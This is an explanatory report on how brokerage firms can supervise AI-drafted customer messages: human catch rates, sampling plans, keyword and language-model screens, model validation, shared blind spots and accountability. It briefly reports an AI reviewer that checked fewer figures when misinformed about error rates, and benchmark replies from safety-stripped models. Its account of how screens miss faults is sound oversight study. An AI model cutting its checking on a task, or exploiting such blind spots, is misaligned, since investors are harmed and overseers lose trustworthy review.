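The evidence on planted faults concerns their use in training. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, several attempts to cure the low-prevalence effect failed, but short practice blocks with many targets and full feedback worked. People who had just finished a block kept a better standard for reporting targets when targets became rare again. A brokerage firm could copy this by giving each principal ten minutes of practice drafts every morning, half of them faulty, and showing the answers straight away. The practice makes people readier to report a fault, so the firm should also expect principals to refuse more sound drafts.

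There is some evidence that accountability reduces automation errors, depending on what people must answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students ran a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Those accountable for other things, such as their response times, showed no such improvement. A firm that reviews its principals on how quickly they clear the queue therefore has no reason from this study to expect them to miss fewer errors.

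### How far the results apply to principals

Most of these participants risked nothing by being wrong, whereas FINRA can discipline a principal personally. That risk may make principals read more carefully, but personal liability fails to make some professionals look things up. Lawyers sign their filings and face sanctions for false ones, yet *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year despite the sanctions. An invented case is about the easiest fault to check. Some of the filers were people without lawyers, and the count, like FINRA's filing results, gives no catch rate.

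The experiments may also overstate how well people check. Participants know that someone is watching, often suspect a trick, and work for only an hour or so, while a principal has the same queue every day and a marketing department waiting. But a principal can look things up and ask colleagues, and may have twenty years' experience with one fund family. Nobody knows how these differences balance out. A brokerage firm shouldn't assume in its procedures that an effect measured on mammograms is the same size for emails, but its direction is probably the same.

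### Better drafts and a lower catch rate

If the low-prevalence effect applies to drafts, a better drafting model will make the principal who checks its work less effective. Using the miss rates from the 2005 experiment purely as an illustration:

| Fault rate | Catch rate | Faults released per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 35 |
| 10% | 84% | 16 |
| 1% | 70% | 3 |

The catch rate falls, but if the firm sends no more messages than before, investors still see fewer faulty ones, because the fault rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. A principal who catches 84% of faults releases the other 16%, so if a model cuts faults to less than 16% of their former number, investors see fewer of them even if the principal stops reading altogether. If the principal catches only one fault in three, as the physicians did, the model needs to cut faults by just over a third for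 the same result.

The outcome is worse if principals deliberately read less as drafts improve. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who weighs time spent checking against time lost to released faults. In the main example, finding a fault that is there takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and putting right a released fault takes 600. The sensible checking time is then 5 × ln(*q* / 0.0085) minutes, where *q* is the fault rate, and below a fault rate of 0.85% checking isn't worth the time. When 10% of drafts are faulty, the worker checks each for about 12 minutes and catches 92% of the faults, but when 1% are faulty, the worker spends about 50 seconds on each and catches 15%.

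In both cases about 8.5 faulty drafts per thousand get out, so the better model saves a great deal of time but doesn't reduce that number. This is true even though the worker is neither lazy nor biased and knows the true fault rate. A worker who overestimates the model does worse. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. When the reviewer's instructions put the drafting model's error rate at a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

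Better models may also leave mostly the faults that are hardest to see. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 drafts are faulty, 40 of them obviously and 10 subtly, through omissions or slanted emphasis. A principal who catches 90% of the obvious faults and 30% of the subtle ones catches 78% overall. If a new model reduces the faults to 4 obvious and 8 subtle ones, the same principal, reading just as carefully, catches only 50%. The number of faults released still falls, from 11 to 6, but most of those that remain are subtle.

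## Reviewing a sample in place of every message

At ten minutes a draft, two principals with six hours a day each would need about 139 working days to read 10,000 drafts. They could read 300 in just over four days. A firm can use that sample to estimate how often its drafts are faulty and decide whether to fix whatever produces them, but reviewing the sample can't stop faulty messages outside it.

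### What 300 messages reveal about 10,000

Suppose a firm picks 300 of the 10,000 messages at random and a principal finds 15 faulty. The estimated fault rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%, or roughly 300 to 800 faulty messages in all. The firm now knows it has a serious problem, but correcting those 15 fixes only about 3% of the estimated 500 faulty messages. The rest will go out unless the firm acts on the 9,700 unread messages.

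If none of the 300 messages sampled from a batch of 10,000 is faulty, the batch could still contain about 100 faulty messages, or 1%. A batch with that many would produce a clean sample about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same upper bound on the fault rate. If one message in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 contains no faulty messages about 74% of the time (0.999 to the power of 300).

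These figures hold only if the principal catches every fault in the sample. With a catch rate of 80%, the upper bound after a clean sample rises to 1.25%, or 125 messages. With a catch rate of one in three, like that of the physicians who checked AI-written replies, it rises to 3%, or 300 messages. Sampling gives principals more time for each draft, but the firm still needs seeded faults to measure their catch rate and calculate the upper bound.

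The upper bound on the fault rate depends on how many messages the principal reads and hardly at all on how many the firm sends. A clean sample of 300 from a million messages puts the fault rate below about 1%, which still allows up to about 10,000 faulty messages. To limit the number of faulty messages and not just the rate, a firm has to check a fixed share of everything it sends.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Share to check, finding no faults |
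|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 faulty messages | 3% |
| Fewer than 10 | 26% |
| None | 95% |

These shares are about the same for 10,000 messages as for a million. The last row covers a single disastrous message, such as an email assuring a retired couple that they cannot lose their savings. A 5% random sample has a 5% chance of including it.

### How firms already sample correspondence

Firms have reviewed samples of their letters and emails to individual customers for decades. FINRA's predecessors once required firms to review all correspondence about soliciting or executing trades, but relaxed the requirement in 1998 because email had made it hard to follow, according to FINRA's guidance on supervising electronic messages, *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007). FINRA now gives a similar reason for relaxing pre-approval of advertisements.

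The 2007 notice describes random sampling, keyword searches and a combination of the two. A firm can read a percentage of the messages from each branch or employee, and it may want to read more from someone with a disciplinary record. FINRA sets no minimum percentage, but the amount reviewed must be reasonable for the firm's size, business and customers. Firms should also set review deadlines that account for how quickly a review loses its usefulness. A firm with mostly retail customers may need to review more often.

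When FINRA proposed to write risk-based review of correspondence into Rule 3110, two commenters argued that it would weaken supervision, according to FINRA's summary of the responses, but the SEC still approved the rule.

Software can do much of the reviewing. When FINRA announced the rule, it explained that if a search tool scans a message and doesn't select it for a closer look, the firm can still show that it reviewed the message, as long as the tool records the scan. A firm could therefore truthfully record all its correspondence as reviewed even if people had read only 2% of it. The supervisor is still responsible if poor search criteria make the system unreasonable, but an examiner who wants to know how much protection customers get has to ask how many messages people read.

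### Dividing messages by risk

In a simple random sample, principals spend most of their time on messages that are unlikely to be faulty. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 messages quote performance figures or promote complicated products, and 10% of these are faulty, compared with 0.5% of the other 9,500. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of the riskier messages and, on average, about three faulty messages in total. If the firm instead used stratified sampling, taking 200 messages from the riskier group and 100 from the rest, principals would see about 20 faulty messages for the same amount of work.

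FINRA's 2026 proposal lists factors a firm could use to form the groups. They include the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the message, whether it makes a recommendation, whether it contains performance data, and whether earlier reviews found problems with that kind of message.

In exchange, the firm learns less about the routine group. If a sample of 100 routine messages contains no faults, the fault rate in that group could still be as high as 3%, or 285 messages. The firm also has to weight the results by the size of each group to estimate the overall fault rate. In this example, 20 faults in 300 sampled messages looks like a rate of 7%, but the rate across all 10,000 messages is about 1%.

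The method also relies on the firm's guess about where the faults are. If a model leaves the warning about losses out of routine emails to customers over 70, a firm that samples only messages with performance claims will never find out. Randomly sampling some of the supposedly safe messages takes little work and helps guard against a bad guess.

### Searching for suspicious words

A keyword search selects messages that contain words or phrases on a list, such as "guarantee" or "can't lose". It is easy to run on every message, so a reviewer can read a disastrous email that contains a listed phrase even if a random sample misses it.

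The search also selects harmless messages. A disclaimer that the firm does not guarantee returns would cause every email containing it to be selected, so FINRA suggests leaving standard disclaimers out of the search. The messages the search misses are more worrying. The false promise that customers can take their money out of the bond fund whenever they need to contains no obviously suspicious word, and a draft that omits a risk warning may contain no words to search for.

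The best public figures on what screening software misses come from a case about customer complaints, not advertising. FINRA reports that in June 2026 Merrill Lynch accepted a $225,000 fine for misreporting complaints that customers had written in surveys after calling its support centres. The firm had searched the responses with a list of terms it had developed for consumer banking products. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints* describes an unnamed firm with the same fine and matching details. Customers sent that firm more than 220,000 written responses. It reported 2,423 complaints and failed to report over 1,600 more, and its software had missed more than 85% of the unreported ones.

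The search missed at least 1,360 of about 4,000 known complaints, or roughly a third. The share it missed could be higher, because staff may have found some of the reported complaints without the software's help. A list built for the right business would presumably do better. The result may not apply to misleading advertisements, which people write to sound acceptable.

Great Point Capital's software did worse, flagging at most 13% of its representative's misleading emails. That would still have been enough to expose the habit if supervisors hadn't cleared every flagged email. A search with a low catch rate can reveal a fault that recurs hundreds of times, but it will probably miss one that appears once.

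Keyword lists can also get worse without anyone noticing. FINRA fined Raymond James Financial Services $2 million because flaws in its email review system had let millions of emails escape meaningful review over nine years. According to *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder*, a blog post by the surveillance software vendor Behavox, the firm did not regularly test its list and changed the keywords only to reduce false alarms. Removing keywords saves reviewers time immediately, but they don't see the faults that the shorter list misses.

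A firm can test for misses by reading a random sample of the messages that the software did not select. Proofpoint, another vendor, recommends this check, which resembles the compulsory rescreening of cervical smears that a laboratory has passed as normal. In the survey case, at least 0.6% of the unflagged responses were complaints that the firm never reported. A random sample of 500 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of these complaints, and reading it would have taken 17 hours at two minutes per response. A firm that replaces its keyword list with a language model, which can search for meaning as well as words, could test the model in the same way.

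### Holding a batch until its sample passes

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling to decide whether to ship a batch of goods. They inspect some of the items and ship the batch only if the sample has few enough defects. A brokerage firm could do the same with a campaign of 10,000 emails by holding them all while a principal reads 300. The firm would send the batch if the sample had no faults, and otherwise principals would review all 10,000.

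Assuming that the principals catch every fault they read, the plan works like this:

| Faulty messages in the batch | Chance of a clean sample | Average number of faulty messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1 |
| 10 | 74% | 7 |
| 33 | 37% | 12 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 500 | Almost none | Almost none |

The average number of faulty messages sent per batch never rises above about 12, however bad the drafting model is, because a very faulty batch almost always fails review. Sampling after release sets no such limit. The number sent can still vary widely around that average. When a batch has 33 faulty messages, the firm sends all 33 about a third of the time and none otherwise.

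The full review after a failed sample is the weak part, because it would take those two principals 139 working days and in practice they would skim. Even if they spent ten minutes on each draft and caught 80% of the faults, they would miss 100 in a batch with 500. It makes more sense for the firm to find out why the sample failed, correct the model's instructions, and generate and sample a new batch. Drawing another sample from the same batch in the hope of a better result defeats the purpose of sampling. With 33 faulty messages in the batch, a firm that drew up to three samples would have about a 74% chance of getting a clean one.

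Under the current rules, a firm can use acceptance sampling to release correspondence but not promotional retail communications. The method suits a planned campaign, where a few days' delay does little harm, but not a chatbot, because the customer is waiting for the reply.

### Sampling after messages go out

The firm can sample a chatbot's replies only after customers have read them. Unlike testing in advance, the sample includes the questions that customers actually ask, and reviewing it causes no delay. But customers will already have read any faulty replies that the principal finds.

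If a firm reviews a random 3% of its messages, an average of 33 faulty ones go out for each one in the sample (1 divided by 0.03). This average is the same whether the model produces one faulty message a day or a hundred, though the firm discovers the problem sooner at the higher rate. If the principal catches 80% of the faults in the sample, the average rises to 42 for each one caught.

Slow review lets more faulty messages go out. Suppose a chatbot sends 500 replies a day and an update makes 5% of them faulty. For each working day that a sampled reply waits for review, another 25 faulty replies go out, so a two-week backlog adds 250. In 2022, FINRA found that H.C. Wainwright, a New York firm, had reviewed only a small percentage of its emails, in many instances more than a year after they were sent or received. It fined the firm $1.5 million for this and other failures, including not preserving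 text messages. In the chatbot example, a year's delay would add more than 6,000 faulty replies.

A sample is also of little use if nobody acts on the results. Acorns Securities sent some customers account statements that wrongly showed negative holdings in funds, as though they had bet against them. After repeated warnings, it began checking a sample of these statements each month. Its written procedures did not specify how to choose the statements or correct errors, and the firm knew that inaccurate statements were still going out but did no additional reviews. FINRA fined it $200,000. A workable procedure would set the number of faults at which the firm switches the model off, require the firm to search everything sent since the last clean sample for the same fault, and assign someone to write to the affected customers.

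Sometimes a correction comes too late. A customer who moved emergency savings into the bond fund because of the false promise about withdrawals can't get the money out until the next quarterly buyback, even if the firm apologizes immediately. In its 2026 notice proposing to let firms file fund rankings after first use, FINRA acknowledges a similar risk that investors might act on misleading information before anyone corrects it.

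Pre-approval doesn't prevent much early harm either once volume is high enough. On the illustrative curve used earlier, two principals who skim 7,200 drafts a day stop only seven of 360 faults. Investors would lose little if that firm sampled instead, and the firm would gain a decent estimate of its fault rate. But at 72 drafts a day, the same principals can stop 80% of the faults by reading everything, while a 5% sample would stop about 4%. The case for sampling depends on the firm having more messages than it can read, which is partly the firm's own choice. A firm could also have its principals read every message in the riskiest group before release and sample the others.

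### Staff who learn what the firm checks

People who know which messages reviewers check can write the others less carefully. The 2007 notice warns that a broker can get around a keyword search by avoiding the listed words, and FINRA advises firms to keep the list confidential. Rule 3110 allows a firm to share the details of its message monitoring with supervisors only. According to Behavox, Raymond James's branch managers relied on a much weaker method, an honour system in which brokers chose which of their own emails the managers would review.

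Random selection is hard to evade if it happens after the message is written. It deters repeated lapses better than single ones. If 5% of emails are sampled, a broker who sends one misleading email has a 5% chance of having it reviewed, while a broker who sends 50 has a 92% chance of having at least one reviewed.

Employees who write a drafting model's instructions could produce the same effect without meaning to. If marketing keeps revising the instructions until the keyword search flags fewer drafts, the model may end up making the same claims in words that aren't on the list. Random checks of unflagged drafts would help here too.

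A firm can't review a message it never captured, as Arroyave, who used to run compliance technology at a broker-dealer, points out in a comment letter to FINRA. FINRA found that supervisors at Prime Number Capital, another New York firm, knew staff were discussing business on unapproved messaging apps and sometimes took part, and that the firm failed to review or retain hundreds of messages. A random sample of the firm's archive would have included none of them. A firm can log everything its own model writes, so missing messages are more of a concern when a broker gets an answer from a private chatbot account and texts it to a client.

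### How much sampling is enough

FINRA requires a reasonable amount of sampling but has never specified an amount, though a 2019 settlement gives some indication. The Salt Lake City firm Wilson-Davis accepted a $32,500 fine for its email reviews between January and August 2013, according to *FINRA Cites “Unreasonable” Email Review*, a summary by the compliance consultancy Fairview. FINRA considered 100 emails a week too small a sample and some of the search terms too broad.

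Reviewing 100 emails a week is a reasonable way to estimate a fault rate. Over eight months, that is about 3,500 emails, and if they were selected at random and none had faults, the rate would almost certainly be below 0.1%. But FINRA presumably wanted the firm to catch individual violations, and for that the share of emails reviewed matters more than the number. Fairview's summary doesn't give that share, so other firms can't use it to work out how many emails would have been enough.

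Even people who support FINRA's 2026 proposal want a clearer standard. Arroyave asks, "Reasonable according to whom?" and fears that firms acting in good faith will learn FINRA's view only when it examines them. The proposal doesn't make clear whether a firm whose broker uses AI to produce a daily podcast must review every episode to decide how risky it is, or can rely on a documented sampling method. One sensible answer is to sort the episodes by facts the firm already has, such as the product and the broker's record, and then listen to a random sample from the low-risk group to check the sorting.

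Reviewing a fixed percentage of messages would be a simple standard but a poor one. For a firm that sends 200 messages, 5% is ten, and finding no faults in ten is consistent with a fault rate as high as about 25%. For a firm that sends 100,000, 5% is 5,000, and finding no faults in that many would put the upper bound on the fault rate at about 0.06%. A better standard would specify the highest acceptable fault rate, the confidence required, the deadline for review and what the firm must do if the sample fails. For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its messages are faulty, a firm that sends 10,000 would need to find no faults in a sample of about 300. The firm that sends 200 would need a clean sample of about 155, which is most of its messages but only about half as many as the larger firm would review.

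FINRA may be reluctant to write such a standard because it would have to state publicly what share of faulty messages it accepts, while its content rule prohibits every misleading claim. A firm could meet the target and still be liable for each faulty message it sent. But pre-approval also lets some faulty messages through. Among approved communications that firms filed after first use, 10% were noncompliant. A 1% limit would be a tenth of that rate, if the standard counted faults the way FINRA's filing reviews do.

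## Approving the template, the model or the automated reviewer

If a firm finds that 1% of drafts are faulty, it has to change whatever writes or checks them to improve the next batch. Gupta, the data scientist who called reading individual AI drafts theater, concludes in the same letter to FINRA that firms should supervise the model instead of the message. This is system-level approval, in which a person approves something once and many messages then go out under it.

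Approving a template, a model or an automated reviewer leaves different things unchecked. A person who approves a template sees its fixed wording but not the names and figures that software fills in later. A firm that approves the model that writes the drafts judges it by trial drafts and leaves the real ones unread. If the firm approves an automated reviewer that checks every draft and passes some to a person, nobody reads the drafts that the software clears.

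Under the current Rule 2210, approving the template, the model or the automated reviewer does not replace a principal's approval of the communication. A firm can already use these approaches for correspondence and exempt messages, or as a first check before the principal reads a draft.

### Templates and the words that vary

The closest precedent for approving a template is FINRA's filing exclusion, which lets a firm update the statistics and other "non-narrative" information in a filed document without filing it again. FINRA applies this to fund fact sheets, which often come in several versions because a fund sells classes of shares with different fees. A company with 20 funds and five share classes of each has 100 fact sheets. If all the fact sheets present charges and performance in the same format, the company can file only 24 of them (all five for one fund and one for each of the other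 19), but a principal must still approve all 100.

The exclusion makes sense because someone who has read those 24 sheets has seen nearly everything in the other 76 except the numbers. A number can still be wrong, for instance if the software takes an expense ratio from the wrong share class, but a second program can compare each figure with the fund's records.

Some prose that changes between versions also qualifies. A new version may describe market events during the period, as long as it makes no predictions, and may report factual changes in the portfolio or use text from the fund's SEC filings. This part of the precedent is harder to apply when a language model writes the text. A model could fill a template's blank for quarterly commentary with "The fund lost 3% as interest rates rose", which qualifies, or "The fund lost 3% and should recover as rates ease", which does not. Somebody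 has to read the text to tell which one the model wrote. Prospectus text also needs to be read once a model has rephrased it, because the model could turn the bond fund's practice of buying back shares four times a year into "regular access to your money".

A firm could instead have the model choose from paragraphs that a principal has already approved. Ten optional paragraphs allow 1,024 emails, which is too many to read, but a principal could read the ten paragraphs and all 45 pairs in an afternoon. The principal might find that the paragraph about income is misleading without the one about losses, and the firm could program the software to keep them together. The principal would still miss a problem that arises only when three particular paragraphs appear together. Warnings that every customer needs belong in the fixed text, since FINRA doesn't let a firm rely on a linked page to correct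 a message that is misleading on its face.

Approved paragraphs can't answer questions nobody anticipated, and answering those is much of the reason for using a language model.

### Testing the model that writes the drafts

When the model writes freely, the firm has to judge how it behaves across many requests. Gupta wants firms to test it before use on cases based on Rule 2210's standards, such as prohibited claims and omitted risks. For the bond fund, testers might request 3,000 drafts, including emails to retired customers and replies to someone who needs cash next week. Qualified people who didn't configure the model would grade them.

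If the principals found no faults in the test drafts and had missed none, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar drafts are faulty. At 7,200 drafts a day, up to about seven could still be faulty. Reading the test drafts for ten minutes each would take two principals about 42 working days. Validation still requires careful reading, but the firm does most of it once, before launch, and the effort is reasonable if the system stays in use for a long time without changing much.

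It may well change, though, because the vendor may replace the model or the marketing department may rewrite its instructions. Drafts can also become faulty while the model stays the same. If the fund moves from quarterly buybacks to two a year, a sentence that was accurate last week becomes a false promise. This gradual or sudden loss of reliability is called drift. A firm can look for it by rerunning the test cases after every change and sampling live output in between. It should hide some of the test cases from the people who write the instructions, who might otherwise tune the model to the test. Gupta also wants the firm to decide in advance which results would trigger escalation, which makes it harder for a manager to explain away a bad month.

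Gupta also proposes sending high-risk messages, such as those with performance claims, to a person. People outside the business that uses the model would challenge it and document its known failures. An examiner could then inspect the firm's tests as well as a handful of its emails.

### The banking guidance behind the proposal

Gupta argues that the industry doesn't have to invent any of this, because banks already practise model risk management. They developed it for models that estimate quantities such as the chance that a borrower will default. The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which three federal banking regulators issued on 17 April 2026. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

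Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it and then monitors whether it still works as products, customers and markets change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. A principal who reports to the head of sales would probably not be independent enough. If a vendor won't disclose its code or data, the bank should still check that the product performs accurately. A brokerage firm that uses a vendor's language model could do the same by testing the model's drafts.

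SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic models in a footnote that calls them "novel and rapidly evolving", which Gupta's letter doesn't mention. The main definition would probably exclude a drafting model anyway, because it covers methods that produce quantitative estimates. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the same text to national banks, added that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. So Gupta can recommend the guidance as a pattern for FINRA to adapt, but bank examiners don't currently apply it to the kind of system that worries him.

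In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, and monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. How much humans are involved can depend on the consequences of a mistake, whether the bank can reverse it, and the volume of work. This framework is not binding either. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) discloses that AI helped prepare the document and that its content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", though outsiders can't check this any more easily than they can check a principal's signature.

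Even if FINRA adopted SR 26-2 word for word, brokerage firms would still find it hard to measure the model's accuracy. A bank can check a prediction that 2% of its borrowers will default by counting the defaults, but a brokerage firm has no such count of unbalanced emails, because most customers who misread one will never complain. The firm has to rely on people to judge the drafts, and any faults they miss make the model look better than it is. Complaints and FINRA's letters about filed advertising would help, but they cover a small and unrepresentative part of what the firm sends.

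Smaller firms would also struggle to find someone independent to challenge the model. Half of the firms that file communications with FINRA make only a few filings a year, and such a firm is unlikely to employ anyone who can validate a language model. It would probably depend on the vendor's tests, and the vendor has a commercial reason to present those favourably.

Gupta also overstates the case in claiming that the risk "is never a single message". One email promoting the bond fund can mislead 40,000 customers, and a principal can read it in ten minutes. Testing the model makes most sense for large numbers of messages that each pose little risk.

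### Screening every draft

An automated reviewer checks the actual drafts, so it can stop a faulty one before a customer sees it. Suppose a model writes 10,000 drafts, of which 200 are faulty. The reviewer flags 95% of the faulty drafts, which is 190, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 sound ones, which is 490. The 680 flagged drafts go to a principal. If the principal catches 80% of the 190 faulty ones, the principal stops 152 and lets 38 through. The reviewer also missed ten faulty drafts, so 48 faulty drafts go out in total.

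If principals read all 10,000 drafts and still caught 80% of the faults, 40 faulty drafts would go out. With the screen, eight more go out, but the reading falls by 93%, from 139 working days to about nine and a half for the two principals in the earlier examples. No firm with this volume would give principals 139 days to read drafts, so in practice they would skim them without the screen, and far more faulty drafts would go out.

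The principal had seen 38 of the 48 faulty drafts that went out. A perfect screen would reduce the total to 40, whereas a principal who caught 90% of the faulty drafts they saw would reduce it to 29. A firm that already has a screen this good should therefore spend its next dollar on the principal, perhaps on training or more time for each draft.

The screen alone might improve the principal's catch rate, because people miss fewer faults when faults are common, and 28% of the drafts the principal reads are faulty, compared with 2% of all drafts. But 72% of the flags are false alarms, and a principal may get used to dismissing them, as Great Point Capital's supervisors did with all 130 flagged emails. A better drafting model raises the share of false alarms. If only 20 of the 10,000 drafts were faulty, the same screen would send the principal 19 faulty drafts and 499 sound ones, so only 3.7%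 of what the principal read would be faulty.

A firm can change the balance by adjusting the threshold at which the software flags a draft. In the clinical audit by Chatrath and colleagues, two almost equally accurate systems needed very different amounts of human review, which suggests that firms shouldn't choose a screen on overall accuracy. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and a screen's low-confidence answers should be the ones most likely to be wrong. The audit's method can limit the worst outcomes as well as the average. Sometimes no review policy meets the target, and a firm would then have to lower the target or keep the system out of use.

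### When the writer and the screen share blind spots

The 95% figure holds only if whatever caused the drafting model's mistake doesn't also affect the screen, which is often doubtful. A firm might use the same language model for both jobs, or give both the same outdated product sheet, which describes the bond fund as open to withdrawals on any day. With that sheet, the drafting model writes the false promise and the screen finds no conflict.

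Suppose 100 of the 200 faulty drafts have causes like this, and the screen flags only 10% of those but still flags 95% of the other 100. Then 105 faulty drafts reach the principal, who stops 84. The number released rises from 48 to 116, including 95 that nobody has read.

| Situation | Faulty drafts flagged | Drafts the principal reads | Faulty drafts released | Released unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
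| No shared blind spots | 190 | 680 | 48 | 10 |
| Half the faults shared | 105 | 595 | 116 | 95 |
| All the faults shared | 20 | 510 | 184 | 180 |
| Half shared, second screen added | 195 | 1,151 | 44 | 5 |

The last row adds a second screen that uses a different model and its own copy of the prospectus. It flags 95% of all faulty drafts and 5% of sound ones, independently of the first, and the principal reads any draft that either screen flags. The second screen catches most of the faulty drafts that the first misses, but it nearly doubles the principal's reading, mostly because the two screens wrongly flag different drafts. If the second screen also relied on the old product sheet, the principal would do the extra reading but find few additional faulty drafts.

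Shared blind spots are hard to notice from inside the firm. The principal's workload falls from 680 drafts to 595, and fewer drafts fail, so the drafting model appears to be improving. The screen could still catch 95% of the faults that people invent to test it. A random sample of the drafts that the screen cleared, like the one suggested for keyword searches, is a better test because it contains the drafting model's own mistakes. Among 300 such drafts, people should find about three faulty ones if half the faults fall in shared blind spots, but usually none if the screen works as it should.

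The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 describes the same danger among ordinary bank models. It advises banks to consider risk in aggregate, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can all go wrong at once. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens when one language model checks another's financial advertising, so the figure of one half in the example is a guess.

### What tests of language models have found

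No published test appears to have measured how well language models find breaches of Rule 2210. The closest recent one, *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses Chinese financial rules and chatbot conversations. It defines 35 types of violation based on 3,120 regulatory documents. Three financial experts labelled 1,020 pairs of questions and replies. The replies ranged from refusals to instructions for breaking the rules, and 31% were violations.

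| Model | Score on replies (F1) |
|---|---|
| FinGuard | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 53 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 19 |

F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The screen in the worked example would score about 92 on this benchmark, higher than any model in the test. If GPT-5.1's catch rate equalled the share of its flags that were correct, it caught 64% of violations and wrongly flagged 16% of acceptable replies. At those rates, a screen would send the principal about 1,700 of the 10,000 drafts, and 98 faulty ones would go out. On the same assumption, FinGuard would send the principal about 810, and 63 faulty ones would go out.

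These figures help set expectations, but they are poor predictions of results at a brokerage firm. The general models were given only instructions, and stronger ones have since been released. FinGuard had an advantage because its developers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, trained it on material from the same process that produced the test. An ordinary fund email could be easier to judge than the test material, because many of the test questions were worded to hide their purpose and some of the replies came from models with their safety training removed. It could also be harder, because a sentence that slightly plays down a risk is less blatant than advice on illegal fundraising.

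Some details apply to advertising review better than the scores do. The experts initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels, and 30 cases stayed in dispute after discussion. Principals would presumably disagree at least as often about what is fair and balanced, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a screen's accuracy. When the models judged customers' questions, FinGuard did best on violations of clear procedural rules and worst on those that depended on intent. A screen for advertising would probably find a missing expense ratio more easily than a slanted paragraph. In about 3% of the pairs, an acceptable question got an unacceptable reply, so a firm that screens only customers' questions would miss some of its chatbot's unacceptable replies.

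Dou and colleagues also tested FinGuard on 100 questions that experts had written to violate policies it had not seen. It scored 68, and 94 after further training on material generated from those policies. Since every question was a violation, these scores mean it caught 52 and then 88 of the 100, and the test couldn't detect false alarms. A firm that buys a screen should expect a similar drop on its own procedures until someone adapts it. After the SEC's October 2026 decision to allow some projected returns, a screen built for the old rule would also raise false alarms by flagging sentences that are now lawful.

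An older comparison supports the same conclusion. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models, some already dated, on checking passages from financial reports against accounting rules. The models did much worse on the German rules than on the international ones, probably because of the language. The instructions that worked best for one model also didn't necessarily suit another, so a firm that replaces the model in its screen needs to retest the instructions, even if the new model is generally better.

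Related models can miss the same violations. Dou and colleagues print two that three models from Alibaba's Qwen family all passed as safe. In one, a user wanted to make risk controls less sensitive for chosen partners and presented this as a way to reduce false alarms. FinGuard, which its developers built from one of the three models, caught both, so training on the relevant rules can apparently remove a blind spot that a model inherits. But Dou and colleagues chose the two cases as illustrations, and two cases can't show how common shared misses are.

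### Supervising the automated reviewer

Arroyave, the former compliance technology manager, objects that FINRA discusses AI mostly as a tool for writing messages. Once software reviews messages, it becomes one of the firm's supervisory controls and needs to be supervised itself. Arroyave wants firms to validate the model and its instructions, monitor both misses and false alarms, and record which version reviewed each message. Without these checks, a firm could formally satisfy the rule while the software "fails quietly".

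Zhang and colleagues point out that the same prompt may not produce the same output twice. An examiner who reran the screen two years later could get a different answer, so the firm has to store the original decision along with the version and instructions used. Zhang and colleagues' document evaluation tool logs every run and links each finding to a passage in the source. They demonstrated it on one simulated review of a research paper, which shows that such records are feasible, but they reported no figures on the accuracy of the reviews.

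Arroyave also wants people to make the final decision on ambiguous or slang-heavy messages. Arroyave argues that AI can't reliably interpret phrases such as "I got murdered on that position", but the letter cites no test, and a current language model is unlikely to misread such a common idiom. Such slang is also far more common in messages between traders than in firms' advertisements. The polite, procedural request that all three Qwen models passed is a more worrying example.

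A larger weakness is that the software passes a message to a person only if it flags the message as ambiguous. In the example with shared blind spots, the screen cleared 95 faulty drafts without flagging them as doubtful, so a rule that sends every doubtful case to a human would not have caught any of them. Random checks of cleared drafts would help, and they fit Arroyave's demand that firms monitor misses.

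### Who answers for a fault nobody read

The firm is liable for whatever it sends, but that doesn't determine who inside it should be accountable for the ten faulty drafts that the screen cleared in the first example. In a letter, Gupta asks for documentation that an examiner can inspect, and Arroyave asks for "assigned human accountability", but neither says who that should be. For banks, Morrison Foerster's summary mentions accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI.

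The principal who approves the screen and decides how readily it flags drafts is the natural person to hold responsible. That principal can't honestly certify that the messages are compliant, having knowingly accepted that, if the tests are accurate, about ten faulty drafts in every 10,000 will go out unread. The principal can still answer for whether the tests were sound, whether the threshold was defensible and what the firm did when results got worse. This is fair only if the principal has the power to switch the system off. Without that power, the principal becomes the scapegoat Green warns about, answerable for thousands of unread messages instead of a queue of messages reviewed in a hurry.

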